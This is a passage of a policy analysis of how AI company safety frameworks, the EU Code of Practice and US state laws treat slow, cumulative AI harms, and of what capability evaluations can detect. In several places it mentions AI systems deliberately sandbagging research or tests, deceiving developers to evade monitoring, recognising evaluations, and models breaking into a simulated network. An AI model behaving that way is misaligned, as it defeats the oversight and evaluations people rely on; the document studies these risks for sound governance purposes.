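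Anthropic does consider this possibility, which it calls "diffuse sandbagging" (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming). In February, it was the first of eight specific pathways to harm that the company assessed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 classes diffuse sandbagging as a reversible threat in its headings. The report's argument that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from it takes up less than a page, compared with about six pages for other reversible threats from internal use. A short argument can still be a good one. The harm is reversible in that researchers can repeat bad research, but they have to discover that it was bad before they rely on it.

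Anthropic doesn't require malice either. Its threshold includes inadvertent sabotage, and in February it counted innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. But the AI system must exploit, manipulate or tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions.

A slow harm can lack even a single decisive event. For example, banks, hospitals and power companies in thirty countries might use accurate AI systems for twenty years and stop training people to do the work without them. If a long outage then stopped the AI systems, nobody would be able to take over. This could easily count as a destabilisation of global systems, which would meet Anthropic's definition of a catastrophic risk. But it would reach none of the four thresholds, because every AI system did what its owner wanted. The outage would be a catastrophe because of the twenty years without training, since in year 1 it would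 only have been a nuisance. Treating it as the decisive event and protecting against outages would therefore leave the gradual loss of skills unaddressed.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a company can set a threshold for gradual change if it has a fixed baseline. One way to meet this threshold is for AI progress to reach twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest extended rate it observed before AI contributed significantly to AI research. If progress speeds up by 10% every six months, an evaluator who compares each period with the previous one will always find a 10% increase, while one who uses the fixed baseline will find that the speed has more than doubled after eight periods (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Google similarly measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI, although it may still consider marginal risk when it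 decides on a release.

A fixed baseline doesn't help with changes that matter before a model reaches the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it, and that this could already add to the danger. On the evidence in the February report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating for this risk, but it also considered later evidence. An equivalent threshold for the thirty countries would have to take effect while some of them still had trained staff.

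### How Anthropic chooses its threat models

Anthropic requires every Risk Report to state how it chose the risks it assesses. In February, the company argued that concentrating on a few risks should produce better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It then listed its criteria for choosing risks, and slow harms fit some of them well and others poorly.

The main criterion combines how likely the damage is with how large it could be. Anthropic sometimes estimates this roughly as expected damage, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. Anthropic mentions no cutoff year or discount rate, so in principle a disaster in year 50 counts as much as an equally likely and equally large one in year 1.

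Anthropic also considers how hard it is to get early warning of a threat and respond to it. The harder this is, the more it favours prevention. This is a better test than speed, because fast harms are so dangerous precisely when they leave too little time for warning and response. A flaw that stays hidden in a chemical plant's software for fifteen years would score highly, even though it is slow to appear.

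Slow harms are less likely to meet the requirement that AI play a clear role in the risk, beyond other technologies and background conditions. A cyberattack leaves records of which tools the attackers used, but if people's skills decline over twenty years, AI may be only one cause, alongside changes in schools, wages and the age of the workforce. Anthropic also checks its scenarios against history and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or done little damage. That check works well for attacks, which have a historical record, but a slow harm from a technology only a few years old may have no close precedent.

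The August report has three main threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that cyberattacks were not included, though he understood the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own. If that is Anthropic's reason, even a fast harm can be left out for being too small. Anthropic seems to give more weight to a harm's size than to its speed, so a slow harm is more likely to be included than under OpenAI's criteria, provided someone can show that it would be large enough.

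### Harms left to other policies

Both companies say their frameworks are not meant to cover every risk. Google says its framework complements other responsibility and safety practices, which address other risks. Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are "not the only risks we consider important" and refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic gives more detail in the February report. Its researchers study suicide and self-harm, political bias, and models that encourage users' delusions. Its Economic Index tracks AI adoption across the labour market and collects data on how it might affect jobs. In a separate Public Benefit Report, which it plans to publish every year, Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress towards goals including stronger democracy, human flourishing, and benefits that everyone shares.

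This work may suit slow harms better than tests before release. An index that researchers update for twenty years can show a gradual loss of jobs, while a capability test can only show that a model is able to do the work. Studies that follow users over time can also detect gradual changes. But neither company's framework names a finding from such research that would require stronger safeguards or delay a model. If the Economic Index showed that hospitals had stopped training radiologists, Anthropic could act on it, but it has not said at what point it would.

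### Risk Reports and alert thresholds

Companies can also deal with slow harms by repeating their risk assessments. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and actions up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

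The Risk Reports have an advantage in assessing cumulative harms because they cover Anthropic's activities as a whole. In the earlier example of bad advice that costs each user $20 a year, an evaluator who looked at each model separately would see only six months of losses at a time. A report on the whole company could add them up. In February, Anthropic also considered how high the risk would be if every AI developer had similar models and practices. The same approach would extend the total to the whole industry.

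Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, but changed this to six months in October 2024. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. It had also found that the shorter interval made its teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. For a harm that takes decades to develop, an evaluator loses almost nothing by waiting six months and may get a much better measurement.

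Six months is a long time for fast-changing models. Anthropic published the August report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

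The reports do record some changes. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The article is mainly about a fault that lasted much longer than one interval between reports. From May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. The fault continued after Anthropic published its February report. An engineer could confirm this fault by checking whether a filter was on, but there is no equivalent check for a slow decline in people's skills.

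Repeated reviews also depend on tests that can still detect changes in ability. In August, Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels to catch models that might reach those levels before the next full assessment. For example, if a critical level were a score of 70 on some test and models typically gained 5 points between assessments, an alert at 65 would give just enough warning. If the gains rose to 10 points, a model could score 64 at one assessment and 74 at the next, passing the critical level without triggering the alert first. Google may therefore move the alert or test more often when progress speeds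 up. After an alert, it assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level, Google may simply adjust the alert.

These alerts warn of an approaching ability, and their timing depends on how fast models improve. They would work for manipulation if the danger came from a more persuasive model. But if models stopped improving at a score of 60, no alert would ever go off, even if a billion people kept using the models for twenty years. Google also monitors its models after release and reviews the whole framework at least once a year, so it has other chances to notice such a harm.

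### A risk of 0.1% every six months

Even a risk that stays very small in each review interval can become considerable over decades. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a company's models cause a catastrophe in any six-month period. (The figure is only an illustration, and neither company has published such an estimate.) Twenty years contain 40 of these periods. If the risk is constant and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

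1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 0.039,

or about 3.9%. An evaluator could truthfully write "very low" in forty reports in a row, while the people who lived through those twenty years faced a risk of about one in 25.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk stays constant. If better safeguards reduced the risk by 10% every period, the total over twenty years would be about 1%. If it grew by 10% every period, the total would be about 36%. The result also depends on the assumption that the risk in each period is independent of the others. Ten safe years may be evidence that the models were less dangerous than the evaluator thought, in which case the evaluator should lower the estimate for the next ten.

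Anthropic gives its summary ratings, such as "very low but not negligible", without a time period, so "very low" could refer to the months until the next report, the life of a model or all the years to come. The period matters because a constant 0.1% risk every six months adds up to about 3.9% over 20 years. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by stating risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators by stating it per year.

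The sum works for a catastrophe that could happen in any period, such as an attack, but not for a collapse in the thirty countries that stop training staff. In the first five years the chance of a collapse is practically zero, and evaluators could correctly report that ten times in a row. The danger in year 20 builds up over all the earlier years, so evaluators would have to track something like the share of hospitals that could still treat patients for a week without AI.

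## Speed and deadlines in the EU Code of Practice and US state law

Companies choose which harms their frameworks cover, but the law now sets some minimum requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risk". California has a law on catastrophic risks from AI, and a similar one in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws leave out slow harms mainly through the kinds of event that companies have to look for and how long they have to keep watching, although none sets a date after which a harm stops counting.

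The AI Act states its duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so it has to show compliance another way.

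### How companies identify systemic risks

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the companies and products that use the model.

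In the Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn this definition into a procedure. A company starts by listing the systemic risks its model might pose. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes several slow ones, such as risks to public mental health, risks to democratic processes and the concentration of power. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four specified risks:

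- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

Speed matters when the company analyses the nature of a risk. Samwald and colleagues list three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition, and six contributing ones. The contributing characteristics are "high velocity", being difficult or impossible to reverse, growing with a model's capabilities, growing with its reach, setting off further risks, and allowing a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage. The chapter gives no weights and no minimum number, so a slow, repairable harm can still be a systemic risk, although it could not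 be tracked under OpenAI's rule.

The condition about high-impact capabilities is a bigger obstacle for many slow harms. Radiologists could lose their skill at reading X-rays because of image software far less advanced than frontier models. Speakers of a small language could switch to chatbots several years behind the best ones. A company could reasonably say that neither risk is specific to the most advanced models. The case of thirty countries that stop training staff is stronger, because hospitals and power companies might hand over that much work only to the most capable models.

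Under the chapter, however, companies should take the precautionary principle into account and extrapolate current rates of adoption when they identify risks. If the share of hospitals relying on a model rose from 10% to 20% in a year, the company should therefore consider both the risk at 20% and the risk if adoption kept rising at that rate.

For every risk it identifies as systemic, a company must write scenarios, run evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility could help with slow harms, since no test score measures concentration of power, but it also lets a company choose a vaguer standard.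 The company must describe its identification process to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so officials can at least ask why it left out a risk.

### A harm with ten years' latency

Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027 and withdraws it in January 2029. During 2028, an engineering firm uses the model to write control software for a chemical plant. The software contains a flaw that nobody notices, and in 2038 it causes an explosion that kills several workers. The table applies the Code's time limits to this case.

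| Duty | Time limit | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods | Evaluators could find that the model writes flawed code, but they could not observe the explosion |
| Update the report on the model | At least every six months while it is among the company's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | Routine updates end by January 2029 |
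| Monitor the model after release | Until the company withdraws it from the market | Monitoring ends about nine years before the explosion |
| Keep technical documentation | At least ten years after release | The company may delete it in January 2037 |
| Report a death | Within 10 days of learning that the model was involved | The deadline could still apply in 2038, if somebody traced the flaw to the model |

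The 20 days cover designing or adapting an evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. Samwald and colleagues give this period only as an example and say that the time must suit the risk and the novelty of the method. A company that needed a six-month trial could not use the 20 days to justify stopping sooner. But no evaluation before release can wait ten years for a harm to appear, so evaluators have to look for an early sign of it, such as the rate of security flaws in the model's code.

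The chapter defines monitoring after release as ending when the model leaves the market. A company that replaces its models every year or two will therefore stop monitoring each one long before a harm that takes ten years to appear. The company must consider information about similar models when it assesses a new one, which helps if the new model causes the same kind of harm. But it doesn't have to combine the records of successive models into one long series, as a monitoring scheme designed to outlast each model would.

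The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than those for monitoring, but they cause fewer problems for delayed harms. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a harm that appears years after the model's release can still lead to a report. The reporting duty applies "along the entire model lifecycle", but the chapter's glossary doesn't specify whether that lifecycle continues after the model is withdrawn.

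A more practical difficulty is proving what happened. The company has to give the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events that led to it, and an analysis of the model's outputs and the inputs behind them. It must keep information about incidents for five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later. If staff recorded a near miss in 2028 and no incident followed, they could delete the record in 2033. Samwald and colleagues want companies to keep records in advance because evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, but five years is too short for this explosion.

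For a cumulative harm, the exceptions to the six-monthly updates matter more. A company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. If a model stayed the same for three years while its users grew from 100 million to a billion, the company would have to update its report only if the change in use seriously undermined its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. An update would therefore depend on someone noticing that effect.

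### The "similarly safe" exemption

The Code reduces a company's duties for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. If the exemption covers every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

The company can use the exemption only if it foresees no materially different way for the risk to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. It may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, but these could add up to a material increase if the allowance applied afresh to each release.

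In the earlier example, each new model makes a certain fraud 5% more common than the last. If the company considers 5% immaterial, it could fully assess Model A and use the exemption for Model B. If it could then compare Model C with B, D with C and so on, the fraud could double over fifteen releases without another full assessment.

The rules for reference models largely prevent this. A reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. Model B appears to meet neither condition. The chapter doesn't state this directly, but it implies that a model like B has not had a full assessment, because a company whose reference model loses its status must, within six months, find another one or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. The company must therefore compare C and D with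 A, which gives increases of 10.25% and almost 16%, and at some point it can no longer call the increase immaterial.

The baseline can still move, because C becomes a valid reference model if the company gives it a full assessment and finds the risk acceptable. Later models can then be slightly worse than C. The company's own standard for acceptable risk limits the total increase, but only if the company doesn't relax that standard. Models from before July 2025 can also serve as references without a full assessment. This matters less for the leading models of late 2026, which are too capable to count as similar to those older models.

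A cumulative harm can grow even when no model is worse than the last. In the example of bad advice that costs each user $20 a year, twenty successive, equally safe models would produce the whole $200 billion loss. The exemption compares one model's risk with another's, so it can't reveal this total. It is also poor at detecting growth in use, because a benchmark score stays the same however many people use the model. But the chapter lists the number of users as a source of systemic risk, so a large increase could be a reason to refuse the exemption.

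### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies to what it calls catastrophic risk. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses above $1 billion. The definition then adds the words "arising from a single incident". An official analysis by the California State Assembly uses the same wording. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

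- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature first used a different definition from California's. In the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that it passed in 2025, published by the New York State Senate, "critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. A developer's frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The legislature adopted California's definition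 in a later version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 version | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
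| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must come from a single incident | Yes | No | Yes |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Replaced | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

"Single incident" probably applies to deaths as well as property damage, though a lawyer might argue that it applies only to property damage because it comes straight after those words. The list of three things the model must do depends on the same phrase, so if the phrase didn't apply to deaths, any foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths would count, whatever the model did.

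Suppose an AI agent, without human oversight, steals $50 from each of 30 million people over three years. The thefts total $1.5 billion, which would have met the amount in New York's 2025 definition, and theft is on California's list. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, coverage depends on whether the 30 million thefts are one incident, a word that neither law defines. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of SB 53 covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have included the thefts. The legislature dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct", and a court could infer that it wanted a narrower law.

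The $20 losses from bad advice add up to $1 billion every 18 days, but not through a single incident. They would fall outside the definition anyway, because giving poor advice about washing machines is not one of the three listed acts. The same is true of the assistant whose flattery leads 100,000 people a year to stop taking a medicine. For most slow harms, the list of acts is therefore as much of a barrier as the single-incident requirement.

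Neither law limits the time between an incident and the damage it causes. If a model helped a group build a radiological weapon, and more than 50 people died of cancer twenty years after the attack, those deaths would still arise from one incident.

The California and New York laws also require developers to report some warning signs before anyone is hurt. For example, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In California the developer must report this within 15 days of discovering it, and in New York it will have 72 hours. This resembles Anthropic's sabotage threshold, since the deception must be reported even if a catastrophe would be years away.

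Requiring an incident makes practical sense because a developer can tell when a break-in has happened and report it within 15 days, whereas a gradual loss of skills has no specific date from which to count. Both laws leave other legal duties in place, so victims of fraud or bad advice keep any rights they already had. But the definition of catastrophic risk also determines what developers must assess in their frameworks and which dangers SB 53's whistleblower section covers. An employee who warns officials about a slow harm would have to rely on another law for protection, unless the developer had also broken SB 53.

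California has no regular procedure for revisiting this choice. Every year from 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers, but this requirement doesn't extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's new AI office will be able to recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

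### Manipulation in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, serves as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI almost certainly included it because of the EU Code, since manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks and California's definition doesn't mention it.

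The change has put manipulation back on OpenAI's list, but so far it has not restored a published threshold. OpenAI describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For manipulation, it refers to a "risk tier" but doesn't describe one, and calls its approach exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It also thinks that many manipulation risks, such as influence campaigns, are better addressed by monitoring after release than by evaluating models beforehand.

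That argument has some merit for a slow harm. An evaluation before release can measure how persuasive a model is, but only monitoring can find a campaign that somebody has run with it for a year. The Code still requires both. Signatories must evaluate their models for each systemic risk, estimate its probability and severity, and set measurable tiers for manipulation, as for the other specified risks. OpenAI's public summary doesn't show that the company does this, though the full framework, which goes to the AI Office, may contain more.

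OpenAI's definition of manipulation focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. An assistant that gradually made users more dependent or credulous, without anyone directing it, would fit this definition poorly.

In the document, OpenAI also uses California's wording to describe European law. It applies one definition of systemic risk to both, with the example of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The EU has no single-incident condition. OpenAI introduces the example with "including", so the definition can also cover harms that don't come from a single incident, but OpenAI gives figures only for those that do.

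### What regulators can enforce in late 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

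The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI confirmed in July, before the office had its new powers, was one source of pressure. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

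SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Only California's attorney general can seek its penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur these penalties by failing to report an incident or by breaking its own framework. Neither law requires a framework to cover slow harms that fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer's framework may contain no commitments on those harms for it to break.

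Some slow harms may instead come under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which apply to particular uses of AI, whether or not the model is at the frontier. Software that reads X-rays is a likely example. But the EU has postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

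## What a dangerous-capability test can observe

Company frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which show what one version of a model can do within the length of a test. That is enough if the harm, or something close to it, can happen before the test ends. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, typically within a day or two. Such evaluations cannot detect a harm like the radiologists' loss of skill, which takes years of use to develop.

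### From threat model to threshold

Evaluators turn a threat model into a task, have the AI model attempt it, score the attempt and compare the score with a threshold. OpenAI sets some "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of the company's leaders then reviews the evidence and either decides whether the model has reached the capability threshold or asks for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial. The tests should show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI uses a version that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best supporting software available.

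Evaluators limit the length of each run, often by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) rather than by the clock. They usually repeat a task from the same starting point, so twelve runs measure how reliably a model succeeds but not what would happen over twelve days of continuous use. They also test one version of the model with the supporting software available at the time, and the developer may replace that version within months.

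A test's result can depend heavily on when it is run. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the examples of one type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. A model that fails a test may therefore pass it later if someone finds a better way to use the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

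### A break-in that fits inside the test

AISI's Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it, gave it strong defences and planted no way in. The models had to take control of the systems in its research section without human help. The table combines results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with figures reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

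| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

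The method suits break-ins because they have a clear end. AISI could check whether the model controlled the systems, then restore the network and start again. Knowing the cost is also useful because a threat model has to specify what an attacker can afford, and almost any criminal can afford $168. The result also bears directly on OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached that level.

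Even so, the test covers only part of the path to harm. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits: the network was small, it had no real users, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the models' results. The run also ended once the model had control. If an attacker used such control to shut down a hospital, the number of deaths would depend partly on how long the hospital took to recover, which AISI's test could not show.

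### The same test for ten years of lost skill

Suppose evaluators wanted a similar test for the radiologists. They could easily write a threat model in which hospitals adopt an AI model that reads X-rays, radiologists get less practice, and after ten years they no longer notice when the model is wrong. Only studies of people can establish whether and how fast this happens, but assume for now that it does.

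A perfect score on reading X-rays is good news for patients, but it could also mean that doctors lose more of their skill, because hospitals would rely on the AI model more. The score gives some indication of whether hospitals will use the model, since they are unlikely to hand this work to one that does it badly. Their decision also depends on prices, insurers and the law.

Evaluators could test the radiologists instead, by having them read scans without AI. Suppose radiologists find 90% of tumours at the start, and those who use AI lose one percentage point a year. The table shows how many readings evaluators would need from AI users and from a group that had never used AI to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

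| Observation window | Loss of skill | Readings needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.08 points | About 2.4 million |
| Six months | 0.5 points | About 58,000 |
| One year | 1 point | About 15,000 |
| Ten years | 10 points | About 200 |

Four weeks is about 20 business days, which the EU's Code gives as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent and that skill declines steadily. If radiologists kept their skill for six years and then lost it quickly, no number of readings in the first year would reveal the later loss.

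Evaluators can therefore score this harm if they wait long enough, but waiting causes problems at the other steps. AISI can restore its network after a break-in, but nobody can restore the radiologists' old skills and rerun the decade. If hospitals changed models every six months, they would use twenty in that time, and the result would not apply to any single model. The result would also come far too late to affect the first model's release. Some hospitals would have to do without AI for ten years, which might be unethical if the models found more tumours than people did.

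### From a score to harm in the world

Estimating real harm from a test score is difficult, even when the harm would happen quickly. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to combine capability tests with other evidence to estimate risk. Real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure. Most tests examine a model by itself, although in use it may interact with other AI systems. Few tests involve a representative number of people. More realistic tests tend to be slow and expensive.

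A rough estimate of the damage from cyberattacks shows how much a test leaves open. Suppose criminals make 500 attempts a year with a model's help, 30% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is

500 × 0.3 × $2 million = $300 million a year.

A cyber range helps to estimate the 30%, but the other two figures have to come from sources such as police records, insurers or expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues describe recent work that builds estimates in a similar way, by breaking an attack into steps and using benchmark scores as evidence for some of the numbers. Researchers have applied this approach to nine cyberattack scenarios.

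The damage from radiologists losing skill depends on how much practice they lose, how quickly their skill declines without it and how often the AI model fails. A capability test could help estimate only the last of these, and only if its X-rays resembled those in real hospitals. Ziosi and colleagues see a similar problem with risks to fundamental rights, which a model's performance alone doesn't reveal. They say researchers have no consensus on how to infer real-world impact from capability tests. Companies therefore can't solve the problem by applying an established method more carefully.

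### The safety buffer

Developers also use tests of current models as a warning about future ones. They look for precursors, abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, and rely on the gap between the two, called a safety buffer. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes it can safely keep improving its models until the next test. Google's alert thresholds are one example.

The buffer has to last long enough for the developer to notice the precursor and respond. Let *b* be the time from the precursor to the dangerous ability, *e* the time between evaluations and *s* the time needed to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after an evaluation, so the developer needs *b* > *e* + *s*. If it tests every three months and needs four months to prepare, the buffer has to last more than seven months.

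Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that testing for a precursor ability can fail to warn of a dangerous one. The gap between the two abilities may be smaller than the developer expected, so that models cross it between tests. Or the two may arrive together, with no warning at all, for instance through a breakthrough that improves both. Better supporting software could have this effect without any new training. They consider unreliable forecasts especially dangerous when an AI system is misaligned. Such a system might do harm during training or internal use, before the developer runs its final tests, or it might deliberately do badly on those tests.

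In cybersecurity, evidence since 2024 supports their worry that the gap is small more than their worry that there is no gap. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the dangerous ability were one doubling beyond the precursor, the developer that needs seven months would have had a month to spare at the old rate but would be more than two months late at the new one.

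Results on AISI's earlier range had given warning, though. That range simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 and in April 2026 became the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. About seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy, a much better defended range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

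Tests that measure partial progress give better warning than tests with a single pass-or-fail result. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did when it completed a run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on challenges of varying difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The increase was still large, but the older model's results had already shown some of the ability.

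A warning also has to leave time for decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI had at least acted on incomplete evidence before Astra's release, when it said it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level and increased its testing of safeguards. It has also treated other models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

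This precaution partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, because OpenAI doesn't wait for a test to prove that a model is dangerous. But the company still has to decide when a model's failure on a test is enough to rule out an ability. That is becoming harder because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

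### Fixed baselines and comparisons with rivals

A test of how much a model helps an attacker needs a baseline, meaning the situation without that help. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and it kept this baseline in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. Google and Anthropic also use fixed baselines. Measured against a fixed baseline, many small increases in help eventually add up to a large one.

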